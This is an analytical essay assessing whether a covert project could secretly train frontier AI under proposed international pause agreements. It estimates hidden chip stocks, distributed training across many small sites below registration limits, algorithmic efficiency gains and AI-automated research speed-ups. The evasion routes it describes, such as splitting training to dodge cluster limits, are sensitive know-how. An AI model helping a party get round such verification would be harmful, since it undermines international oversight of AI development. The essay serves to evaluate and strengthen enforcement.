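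The assumption that China starts only a year ahead is not very restrictive, because most of the world's chips are new. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published with an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100e in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. At that rate, if few chips are retired, about 56% of the stock on any date is less than a year old, and 80% is less than two years old. A second year of preparation would therefore add less than 50% to the pool from which a cheater could divert chips. The extra year might still help a cheater spread out its purchases and attract less attention.

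Misusing declared data centres could yield as much covert computing power as hiding chips. According to Epoch AI's figures, China had 8% or 9% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. If it kept that share, it would have around 17 million H100e at the start of 2029. The scenario gives its covert project 500,000 H100e, which is about 3% of that total. Searching for hidden chips therefore protects very little unless monitoring of declared sites is accurate to within a few per cent.

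### A shrinking share

A stock of chips hidden at the start is hard to replenish, because every later purchase risks detection and there may be little to buy if auditors control the factories. Chips also break down. If 7% failed each year and nobody replaced them, about half would be left after ten years. The remaining chips would use more electricity per operation than newer designs, so the covert project would need more power and cooling than a modern site of equal capacity, and both can reveal the project.

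A hidden stock of chips becomes a smaller share of the world total as the rest of the world adds hardware. At the forecast growth rate, 500,000 H100e would fall from 0.25% of a world stock of 200 million to 0.11% of the total after one year and 0.05% after two, even if no chips failed. The smuggled stock's share has already begun to shrink. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100e was 3% of the world total at the end of 2025, but would be 0.33% of the total that Plan A assumes for 2029.

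This dilution helps only while owners of declared chips may use them to advance the lawful frontier, as they could under Plan A until the pause. The MIRI draft would not allow this, so under it the number of hidden chips matters more than their share of the world's stock. The number would matter even more if states dismantled the chip industry altogether. A hundred thousand hidden chips would be less than 0.1% of a world stock of hundreds of millions, but they might power the largest AI project on Earth if everyone else had scrapped theirs.

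### From chips to training runs

The rated speed of an H100 is about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so developers get only a fraction of that, called the utilisation. With a utilisation of 40%, 500,000 H100e deliver

500,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

In a month, or about 2.6 million seconds, the covert project in Plan A's scenario could perform roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about the same amount, and that was then the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published a figure. The covert project could therefore repeat the biggest known run of 2025 every month.

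| Hidden stock in 2029 | H100e | Share of 200 million | FLOP per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom of Plan A's range | 200,000 | 0.1% | 2 × 10²⁶ |
| Scenario branch | 500,000 | 0.25% | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Top of Plan A's range | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 2.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Alexander's summary | 3 million | 1.5% | 3.2 × 10²⁷ |

These totals may be too low. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* calculates that 27 million H100e could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days, around three times as much per chip as these totals imply. Part of the difference may come from numerical precision, because the rated speed used here is for 16-bit numbers and an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit ones. A threefold error would matter when comparing the totals with a fixed training limit, but much less when comparing them with other projects,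 which could use the same precision.

The result is harder to compare with the frontier of 2026, because no public estimates exist for the training runs of that year's closed frontier models. Epoch AI identified Grok 3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its dataset above 10²⁶ FLOP, and its extrapolation gives about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. The covert project could match a run of that size in under a week, but such runs will be ordinary by the time an agreement like Plan A begins.

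A single training run takes only part of a developer's computing power. Researchers also need chips to test ideas, generate training data and run the models that help them. For this reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a separate effort to estimate how much computing power the five largest American developers use for research and for serving customers.

The corresponding figure for a covert project is its hidden share, which is its computing power as a fraction of what the whole frontier used for research before the agreement. In Plan A's scenario, about half of the 200 million H100e go to research, so 500,000 hidden H100e give a hidden share of 0.5%, and 1.5 million give 1.5%. (Alexander's 1.5% is a different figure, a share of all chips.) On these numbers, a covert project could easily train a large model, but it would have only 0.5% to 1.5% of the hardware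 that the frontier had been using to discover how to train better ones.

A far smaller stock would be enough to break the agreement in the MIRI draft, which sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. Half a million H100e would pass that limit in less than an hour and a half, and about 1,000 would pass it in a month.

### Many small sites

Half a million H100s would draw about 350 megawatts for the chips alone. A single site of that size would need an equally large power source, and Plan A places its hypothetical covert project beneath a hydroelectric dam. A cheater might instead split the work among thousands of small sites, each using too little electricity to raise suspicion.

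Training normally takes place in one cluster because the chips constantly exchange results. In distributed training, each site works on its own part of the data, calculates how the model's numbers should change, and shares the changes over the internet. Internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre, so developers have usually considered distributed training impractical for large models.

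The MIRI draft forbids this kind of training, but its original wording made the ban hard to enforce. It applied a limit of 16 H100e to each cluster, and counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same building, had a fast connection or worked together over a network. Inspectors who found a site below the limit would have had to prove that it was working with others, which the owner could have denied.

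MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) summarises a study of the loophole, based on a review of published experiments and a simulator that extrapolates from them to networks larger than anyone has tried. In response to the results, MIRI added a rule that a cluster must also be registered if its chips have more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total, as much as 16 H100s have. This reduces the number of chips that fit into an unregistered site, so a cheater training a frontier-scale model would need five times as many sites, and the cost would nearly double.

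At 16 H100e per site, 500,000 H100e would fill more than 31,000 sites and cost over $15 billion at 2025 prices. Technicians would have to visit each site for installation and repairs. MIRI considers it impossible to guarantee that nobody involved would report the network, and thinks that an inspection of one site might expose the others. It concludes that the network would be very unlikely to stay secret.

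The argument about people seems stronger than the exact cost multiples. Those come from a simulator run at scales no experiment has reached, and better methods for slow connections would lower them. Spreading out the chips doesn't reduce the number of people who install and repair them, and may well increase it. MIRI is also confident partly because it expects the coalition to locate a very large percentage of existing chips on the first day, which the smuggling estimates suggest would be difficult.

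MIRI's reassurance also applies only to frontier-scale training. If the sites worked together with no loss of efficiency, about 60 of them could hold the 1,000 H100e needed to pass 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and a small, trusted team could look after them. The resulting model would not be dangerous by 2025 standards, since DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation. But Astral Codex Ten warns that chips and algorithms improve every year, and that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous system, no agreement of this kind can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

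## How far would better algorithms stretch hidden computing power?

A covert project that never adds a chip can still become more capable, because training methods improve. If a new method halves the computation needed for a given result, it doubles the chips' effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* compares two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Both took the same amount of computation to train, but the newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Comparisons among GPT models on this test imply that the computation needed for a given score fell two- to fivefold a year.

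These gains are only loosely "algorithmic," since some come from better training data and some from post-training, in which developers refine a model that has already learned from a huge body of text.

### How researchers measure it

Researchers infer algorithmic efficiency from each model's release date, training computation and test results, because they can't observe it directly. Some pick a level of capability, find the least training computation any model had needed to reach it by each date, and measure how fast that amount falls. Others fit an equation that predicts capability from computation and time, and attribute to better methods any improvement that computation doesn't explain.

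The usual historical estimate is that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which covers hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and excludes post-training. Epoch AI lists a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. Other sources also give three or four times a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that the agreement is a coincidence, because some of these figures measure efficiency in training a model and others measure efficiency in running a finished one.

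Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single capability scale. They assumed that

capability = k × log(training computation) + b

where k is how much capability rises with extra computation and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same recipe, since the differences between those should come from computation alone. The average k was 0.168, while b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

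e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in an exponent. One of Meta's model families gives a factor of 4 and another gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50. The three families contain only twelve models in total.

Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (MIRI, 2025) gives the highest estimates. It uses models from 2023 to 2025 and a capability index that averages ten benchmarks. For each level of the index, Scher fitted a line through the models that reached it with the least training compute. The compute needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average weighted by his own judgement.

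The individual lines range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year, so neither summary is very reliable. Scher notes that the line for one capability level is distorted because it starts with Grok 3, which xAI trained with an enormous amount of computation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less, so the line overstates progress, since algorithms hadn't improved tenfold in that week. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

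Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote the Rosetta Stone paper, objected that developers tune newer models more closely to benchmarks, and that reasoning models save on training by doing more computation each time someone uses them. He still agreed that threefold is too low for what Scher was measuring. Their forecasts for the following year were similar. Scher expected the cost of reaching one particular score to fall 20-fold, and Shah expected it to fall about 13-fold.

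### Catching up is cheaper than going first

Scher measured catch-up progress, the decline in the computation needed to match a capability that somebody already has. Frontier progress is the extent to which better methods help a project do something that no model has done before. It is harder to measure because it depends on what older methods would have achieved with more computation than anyone gave them.

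Catching up is probably faster. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and can train on the leader's answers, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability with 3% of the computation. But distillation needs a teacher, and Epoch AI points out that if nobody has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can only reproduce the results of 10²⁵ FLOP with less computation, not give anyone higher capabilities.

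So a covert project should expect to slow down as it passes the lawful frontier. Under Plan A, it could advance at roughly the catch-up rate until it matched the permitted models, and then at the frontier rate. Under the MIRI draft, it would have little catching up to do, because it could start from an existing model trained with more computation than the draft permits.

### What the same chips could do later

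If efficiency rises by a factor r each year, a fixed stock of chips gains a factor of ten in effective compute after

12 × log(10) / log(r) months.

The table also gives the time for a 200-fold gain. A project with a hidden share of 0.5% has 1/200 of the hardware that the frontier used for research, so a 200-fold gain would give it as much effective compute as the frontier's researchers had when the agreement began.

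| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Months to a tenfold gain | Months to a 200-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3× | 25 | 58 |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 15 | 35 |
| Epoch AI's best guess, with post-training | 10× | 12 | 28 |
| MIRI, median (catch-up) | 16× | 10 | 23 |
| MIRI, weighted average (catch-up) | 60× | 7 | 16 |

Epoch AI's best guess has an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and Epoch says this estimate might change from day to day. The two MIRI rows apply only while the project is behind the best model it can learn from.

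A limit set in FLOP would weaken quickly at these rates. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at half their peak speed performs about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP a year. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years the cluster could do in a year what previously required 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1.

A tenfold gain in effective compute is less dramatic than it sounds, because frontier developers were also adding chips before the agreement. On Ho and colleagues' scale, frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, and better methods alone would have given about 0.3. A project that kept its hardware fixed but matched the whole field's algorithmic progress would therefore make six or seven months of frontier progress in a year. Their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units for better methods gives two to eleven months.

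### Gains that appear only at scale

These rates reflect the whole field's work at a time when the computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year. A covert project would have only a small share of the field's hardware, and its supply would not grow.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out where the historical gains came from. They removed improvements one at a time from a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and measured how much more computation it then needed. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over LSTMs, the networks that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was only 7.9-fold. Even including published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested, such as better data, the total was below 100-fold, whereas the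 threefold-a-year study had found a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Experiments with training runs of different sizes accounted for much of the missing gain. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the performance target rose. Extrapolating to the large runs of 2023 suggests a 352-fold gain from switching from LSTMs to early transformers, another 3.7-fold from a better rule for balancing model size against data, and 2.6-fold from all other changes together. For very small runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP, total progress since 2012 may have been only 20-fold, or about 1.3-fold a year.

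A covert project as large as the one in Plan A's scenario wouldn't be small in this sense, so it could use every method known to work at large scale. But once it had adopted the transformer and trained the largest model its chips allow, the transformer's advantage would stop growing.

Gundlach and colleagues show that estimates of efficiency growth depend heavily on the starting point. They consider a series of ever larger transformers that use "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network processes each word. The efficiency of this series rises 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but relative to ordinary transformers it stays at twofold and does not grow. A covert project would start from present-day methods, so the comparison with transformers is the relevant one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise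 capability only as long as a developer has the training compute to use them.

There are good reasons not to rely heavily on this. The experiments stopped at around 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for LSTMs, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate the trend by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* looked for the same effect in historical data and found it negligible. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test it.

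Better data may also matter more than better networks. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Beren Millidge, 2025) contrasts Llama 2, which learned mostly from lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which learned from vast amounts of synthetic mathematics and code. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han ran small experiments combining old and new training recipes with old and new datasets. The newer data helped more than the newer recipes. Epoch AI notes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this more easily than gains from scale do.

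Data can make a covert project's models more capable without more chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and a secret buyer cannot approach the same suppliers openly. Making synthetic data instead would take time on the hidden chips.

### What a discovery costs

A project short of chips might also find fewer new methods. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, added up the computation in the experiments that introduced each of 36 innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Developing the transformer took one machine with eight chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways to do the same mathematics, although some of those needed many chips for a short test. About half of the 36 would have been possible with no more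 than eight H100s.

The computing requirements of algorithmic innovations are growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 1,000 H100s and, excluding innovations that need almost no computation, about 10²⁴ FLOP. Plan A's covert project would have 500 times that number of chips.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the total omits failed attempts and most of the later tests at full scale. Those tests can be decisive. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas look bad at small scale but good at large scale, so a project that can test only small models may discard its best idea. But even if a discovery took a hundred times as much computation as Barnett's figure, the covert project would need only about six days to perform it.

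That result suggests that limited computing power does little to slow any single discovery. But frontier developers can run many more such searches at once and check more of the results at scale.

### Compute dependence

The exponent α, or compute dependence, measures how strongly research speed falls when computing power falls. If a project has a hidden share s, it discovers new methods at

s^α

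times the pace of the whole field before the agreement. With α = 0, chips make no difference. With α = 1, a project with 0.5% of the hardware makes 0.5% of the progress. The table starts from the sixfold rate and leaves out anything that the project learns from others.

| α | Research speed at s = 0.5% | Months to a tenfold gain | Research speed at s = 1.5% | Months to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
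| 0 | 100% | 15 | 100% | 15 |
| 0.25 | 27% | 58 | 35% | 44 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 218 | 12% | 126 |
| 0.75 | 2% | 820 | 4% | 360 |

At a hidden share of 0.5%, raising α from 0.25 to 0.5 increases the result from five years to eighteen. Tripling the hidden stock has a smaller effect. Barnett's results suggest a low α and Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest a high one, but neither study measures α.

The formula probably underestimates what a single project could achieve, because rival companies keep secrets from one another and use some of the frontier's hardware to repeat each other's experiments. A single project can avoid that waste. But the formula also leaves out the disadvantage of the project's smaller staff, which matters less if AI systems do much of the research.

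The slowdown may also be delayed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that AI progress will slow perhaps two to three years after growth in computing power does. A covert project might likewise keep progressing for a while by testing ideas that researchers had before the agreement but had not yet tried.

### What leaks from the open world

A covert project doesn't have to discover everything itself. Of the 17 innovations that Barnett lists for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek developed five and took twelve from others. Its true share may be even lower, since developers tend to cite their own work. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* presents DeepSeek-V3 as an example of progress with limited computing power, but much of that progress came from outside DeepSeek.

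If outside researchers publish everything and improve algorithmic efficiency sixfold a year, a secret project whose own research runs at 7% of that pace gets nearly all of its progress from them. Losing half its chips would set the project back by less than five months. Without access to the published research, its efficiency would improve by only about 13% a year.

Published methods produce a lead only when a ceiling stops rivals from using them too. During Plan A's pause, every new method that reduced the computing power needed for training would help a covert project move ahead of developers who kept to the agreement, even if those developers had created the method only to cut their own costs.

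### Growing through chips

Plan A tries to limit this by making most permitted progress come from larger training runs. It accepts that a new approach to AI would go straight to any covert project, because companies must publish their research. It would therefore steer companies towards improvements that spread less easily, such as huge libraries of practice tasks, methods designed around particular hardware, and methods that pay off only at large scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that last category is large.

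This choice depends on the permitted stock of chips growing, and that growth creates Davidson's "dry tinder". In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one participant favoured limiting chips instead of research, an approach called "Plan A*", and thought it could often gain 15 to 30 years on its own. Kokotajlo's team counts it among about five plans that can compete with theirs. *Additional research for Plan A* adds that a version that limits computing power would be easier to enforce.

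Plan A* would do less to hold back a covert project, because published research would keep making the hidden chips more useful. The plan works best if α is high, because a worldwide chip shortage would then slow everyone's discoveries. If α is low, algorithms would keep improving at close to the old pace, and the covert project would benefit.

### A much more efficient method

Steering research towards scale does not rule out a sudden jump in efficiency. Suppose someone finds a learning method that is a thousand times as efficient. With it, 500,000 H100e could do what would have taken 500 million, more than the 200 million that Plan A assumes for the whole world in 2029. Ordinary progress, at sixfold a year, would take almost four years to produce the same gain.

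A critic in the same discussion thinks that researchers will probably find such a method, that it could make AI superhuman on modest hardware, and that Plan A would let them publish it. He wants governments to restrict advanced AI knowledge as they restrict nuclear secrets. Researchers would need security clearances, and Chinese officials would be constantly present in American laboratories, as American officials would be in Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project replied that Plan A makes significant attempts to slow algorithmic progress. If companies have to share their discoveries, they also have less reason to race for them. Another participant doubted that a small laboratory could find such a method, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. But that figure describes the methods found so far, and the critic is worried about a different kind.

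Secrecy would keep the method from smaller states and private groups. It would do much less to keep it from the two governments that signed the agreement, because each would learn of it through officials posted in the other's laboratories. Each government could then use the method in secret and would know that the other could too.

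## How much would AI-run research speed up a hidden project?

A covert project is short of chips, and also of people, because anyone who joins could expose it. AI systems that do research would ease the shortage of people. They could also make progress accelerate with each generation, as better AI does more research and so produces better AI, a loop researchers call recursive self-improvement. The research speed-up, U, is the factor by which AI systems doing research speed up progress, compared with the pace before the agreement. With a U of 3, a project does in one year what would otherwise take it three. If an agreement outlaws capability research, as the MIRI draft does, only a cheater benefits from this speed-up.

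### How the loop works

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson explain the loop with a toy example in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research nonprofit Forethought. One AI worker, meaning a copy of an AI system that does research, writes a paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so after two months the same chips can run two workers. But ideas get harder to find. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two workers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four workers need four and a half months. Progress then slows even though the workforce keeps doubling.

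Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers. Two workers finish them in a month and a half, and if the pattern continues, each later doubling takes less time than the one before. Mathematically, the software would become infinitely good after eight months. Physical limits would stop the improvement at some point, but nobody knows when.

The standard model replaces papers with cumulative research effort. Let A be the software level, which is how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and R all the research effort spent so far. In suitable units,

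A = R^r

where r is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. If AI does all the research, the workforce has meanwhile doubled, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. At r = 1.2 that is about 11% less time, and at r = 0.8 about 19% more. At exactly 1, the pace stays constant.

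These percentages compound, so if the first doubling takes a month, ten doublings take about 6 months at r = 1.2 and 25 months at r = 0.8. That thousandfold gain would take almost four years at the old rate of sixfold a year. Progress can therefore stay faster than the old rate for a long time even while it is slowing down.

The formula leaves out duplicated work. Twice as many workers usually find less than twice as much, because some of them try the same things. Duplication makes both the acceleration and the slowdown gentler. If twice the workforce raised the rate of discovery by only 41%, each doubling would take 6% less time than the one before at r = 1.2, and 9% more at r = 0.8.

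### Is r above 1?

To estimate r, researchers compare how fast a field's algorithms improved with how fast its research effort grew. For image recognition, Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also lists Epoch's estimates for computer chess (0.8), linear programming (1.1) and programs that solve logic problems (3.5). Because these figures omit post-training and new capabilities, Forethought raises them and arrives at about 1 to 4.

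That range applies to a period when researchers had more chips every year. For a fixed stock of chips, Forethought lowers its best guess to about 0.5 to 2. In a 2025 follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden use 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2.

All these ranges include 1, so the evidence doesn't show whether the loop would accelerate. The adjustments also rest on judgement, and they are larger than most of the differences between the measured values. The fixed-hardware estimates are the ones that apply to a covert project, because it can add very few chips.

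The model also assumes that AI does all the research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyzes the shift from human to AI research by separating two kinds of software progress. Efficiency gains let the same chips run more AI workers, while capability gains reduce the share of tasks that only people can do. If research needs every kind of task, extra AI workers soon stop helping unless that share keeps shrinking.

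At Anthropic, human code review became the bottleneck as the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more of its code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old speed, the whole job can go at most five times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A covert project can't easily hire more reviewers to speed up the human share of the work.

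### Experiments need chips

AI workers could propose thousands of new training methods, but testing them takes computing power. Adding many more AI workers would speed up research a great deal if careful thought can replace most tests, which would make labour and computing power substitutes. If the two are complements, meaning research needs both, AI workers without enough chips for experiments would be idle most of the time.

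In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to determine whether computing power and researchers are substitutes or complements, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages in those years, and they measured how much more of it the companies gave each employee in response. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in computing power per employee when the relative price changes by 1%. Values above 1 mean that the inputs are substitutes, and values below 1 mean that they are complements.

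The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between chips and labour was 2.58, which makes them good substitutes. But frontier models were growing, and a test that was informative for GPT-2 may be useless for GPT-4. A second estimate therefore assumed that research requires experiments near the size of the largest training runs. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra AI workers achieve nothing without more experiments.

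The data are too weak to choose between the two models. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research computing. They took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. An Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is very different: experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Because Whitfill and Wu assumed the ratio, their number of near-frontier experiments is also an assumption, and a poor basis for estimating how much that number matters. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be "badly wrong".

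The baseline result is also fragile. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing power differently, their estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line.

Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) takes a middle position, in which computing power contributes about two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Doubling the number of AI workers on fixed experimental hardware then raises effort by only 2^(1/3), or 26%. They calculate that this cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. In the simple model, each doubling of software now takes 2^(1/r − 1/3) times as long as the last:

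| r | Each doubling, if only AI labour matters | Each doubling, if chips contribute two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 89% longer |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 41% longer |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 12% longer |
| 3 | 37% shorter | no change |
| 4 | 41% shorter | 6% shorter |

The right-hand column should be used with Forethought's original range of 1 to 4, because the range of 0.5 to 2 already accounts for fixed hardware. Even with the original range, the loop speeds up only near the top.

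Forethought thinks that AI workers could find ways around the shortage of computing power. They could catch mistakes before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear, and learn more from small tests. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computation. Work on prompts, or on the software that surrounds a model, needs few large experiments. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation each experiment needs.

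That last argument depends on what the project does with its gains. If it keeps training models of the same quality, it can run more experiments each month. But to pass the lawful frontier, a covert project has to use the gains to train more capable models. The experiments then have to become more demanding too, and in Whitfill and Wu's second model the project can't run any more of them than before.

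Training time adds further delay because a large run can take months and the next model has to wait for it. Forethought suggests splitting efficiency gains between shorter runs and better models. If training became 30 times as efficient, a project could finish a run in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. This would keep the loop going, though each generation would improve less.

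### AI workers also need chips

Unlike human researchers, AI workers run on the same hidden chips as the experiments, so every chip running an AI worker is unavailable for testing.

Suppose again that chips for experiments contribute two-thirds of research effort and labour one-third. Automating the labour then makes the project more dependent on chips. With a fixed human staff, a project that loses half its chips keeps 63% of its research effort. If AI does all the labour, the best split gives a third of the chips to AI workers and the rest to experiments. Losing half the chips then halves both inputs, so the project keeps only 50% of its research effort.

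AI-run research would also shrink a covert project's research effort relative to that of an unrestrained rival. A project with 0.5% of the frontier's research chips and a tenth of its human researchers would have about 1.4% of the frontier's research effort. Once AI replaced the people on both sides, that share would fall to 0.5%. The project would move faster than before, but its rivals would gain even more from the same AI if they discovered the project and resumed at full speed.

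A hidden project might run many copies of an AI researcher and still get little work from them at first. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a frontier model can afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and the 500,000 H100-equivalents in Plan A's scenario could probably run a similar number. But the first AI able to do all the research may need thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. If it needs 2,000 seconds, 500,000 copies would do the work of 250 people, and running them would leave no chips for experiments.

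Developers already devote a lot of computing power to AI workers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of coding agents a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

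### How much research AI does now

Public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up its own development, as Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* points out. The evidence has to come from inside AI companies, which mostly decide for themselves what to measure and publish.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August (reported in part by Campbell, 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. This share doesn't directly give the speed-up. If people had spent 26% of their time on that work and now spent none, and nothing else changed, the speed-up would be 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35. The real effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller because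 supervision takes time. As of September, Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

OpenAI announced in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because the definition covers only single tasks, a system could meet it without making the company's research much faster.

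According to OpenAI's November update, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes. A covert project has few people to find those mistakes.

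The update also includes a survey that allows a rough estimate of U. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. If computing power contributes two-thirds of research effort and staff the rest, these answers imply that the agents speed up research by a factor of about 1.27 or 1.19, respectively. Even if output were proportional to computing power or to staff, the factors would be only 1.43 and 1.67. People may be bad at judging hypothetical trades, but these researchers use the agents every day and would have to work without them.

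Other surveys produce higher numbers, partly because they cover workers' productivity rather than the speed of a company's research. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic's staff reported gains of about four times. If engineers write code four times as fast, the company's research speeds up by less than that, because experiments take as long as before.

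### Can the loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) examines whether progress would keep accelerating if a developer added no staff or chips. Tom Cunningham of METR and his co-authors measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where each point takes roughly 15% more effective compute. They assume that algorithmic efficiency rises in proportion to research inputs, because both have roughly tripled each year. Each point must then raise research effort by at least 15%, or the next point will take longer to reach.

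Their estimate of the actual gain is about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Spreading the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported over those 16 points gives

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09.

They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough". They also think the fourfold figure is probably too high, which would put the true value further below the threshold.

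But the conclusion depends on r. If r is about 1.8, which is within Forethought's range, 9% would be enough. The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful, so the latest models may add more per point.

Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to improve some parts of training more than others, which could produce a spurt instead of lasting acceleration. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. After that, progress depends on the parts that AI is worse at improving. A spurt could still matter to a covert project if it came when little work remained.

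### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests that AI has already sped up progress considerably. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal estimates of progress and interviews with its researchers. METR published the results on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the summary in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3, and that AI probably accounts for most of the increase.

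U is about 1.5 if AI accounts for just over half of the extra progress, and 2 if it accounts for all of it. These values are consistent with Cunningham's calculation, because AI can double the pace of research without the pace continuing to rise by itself.

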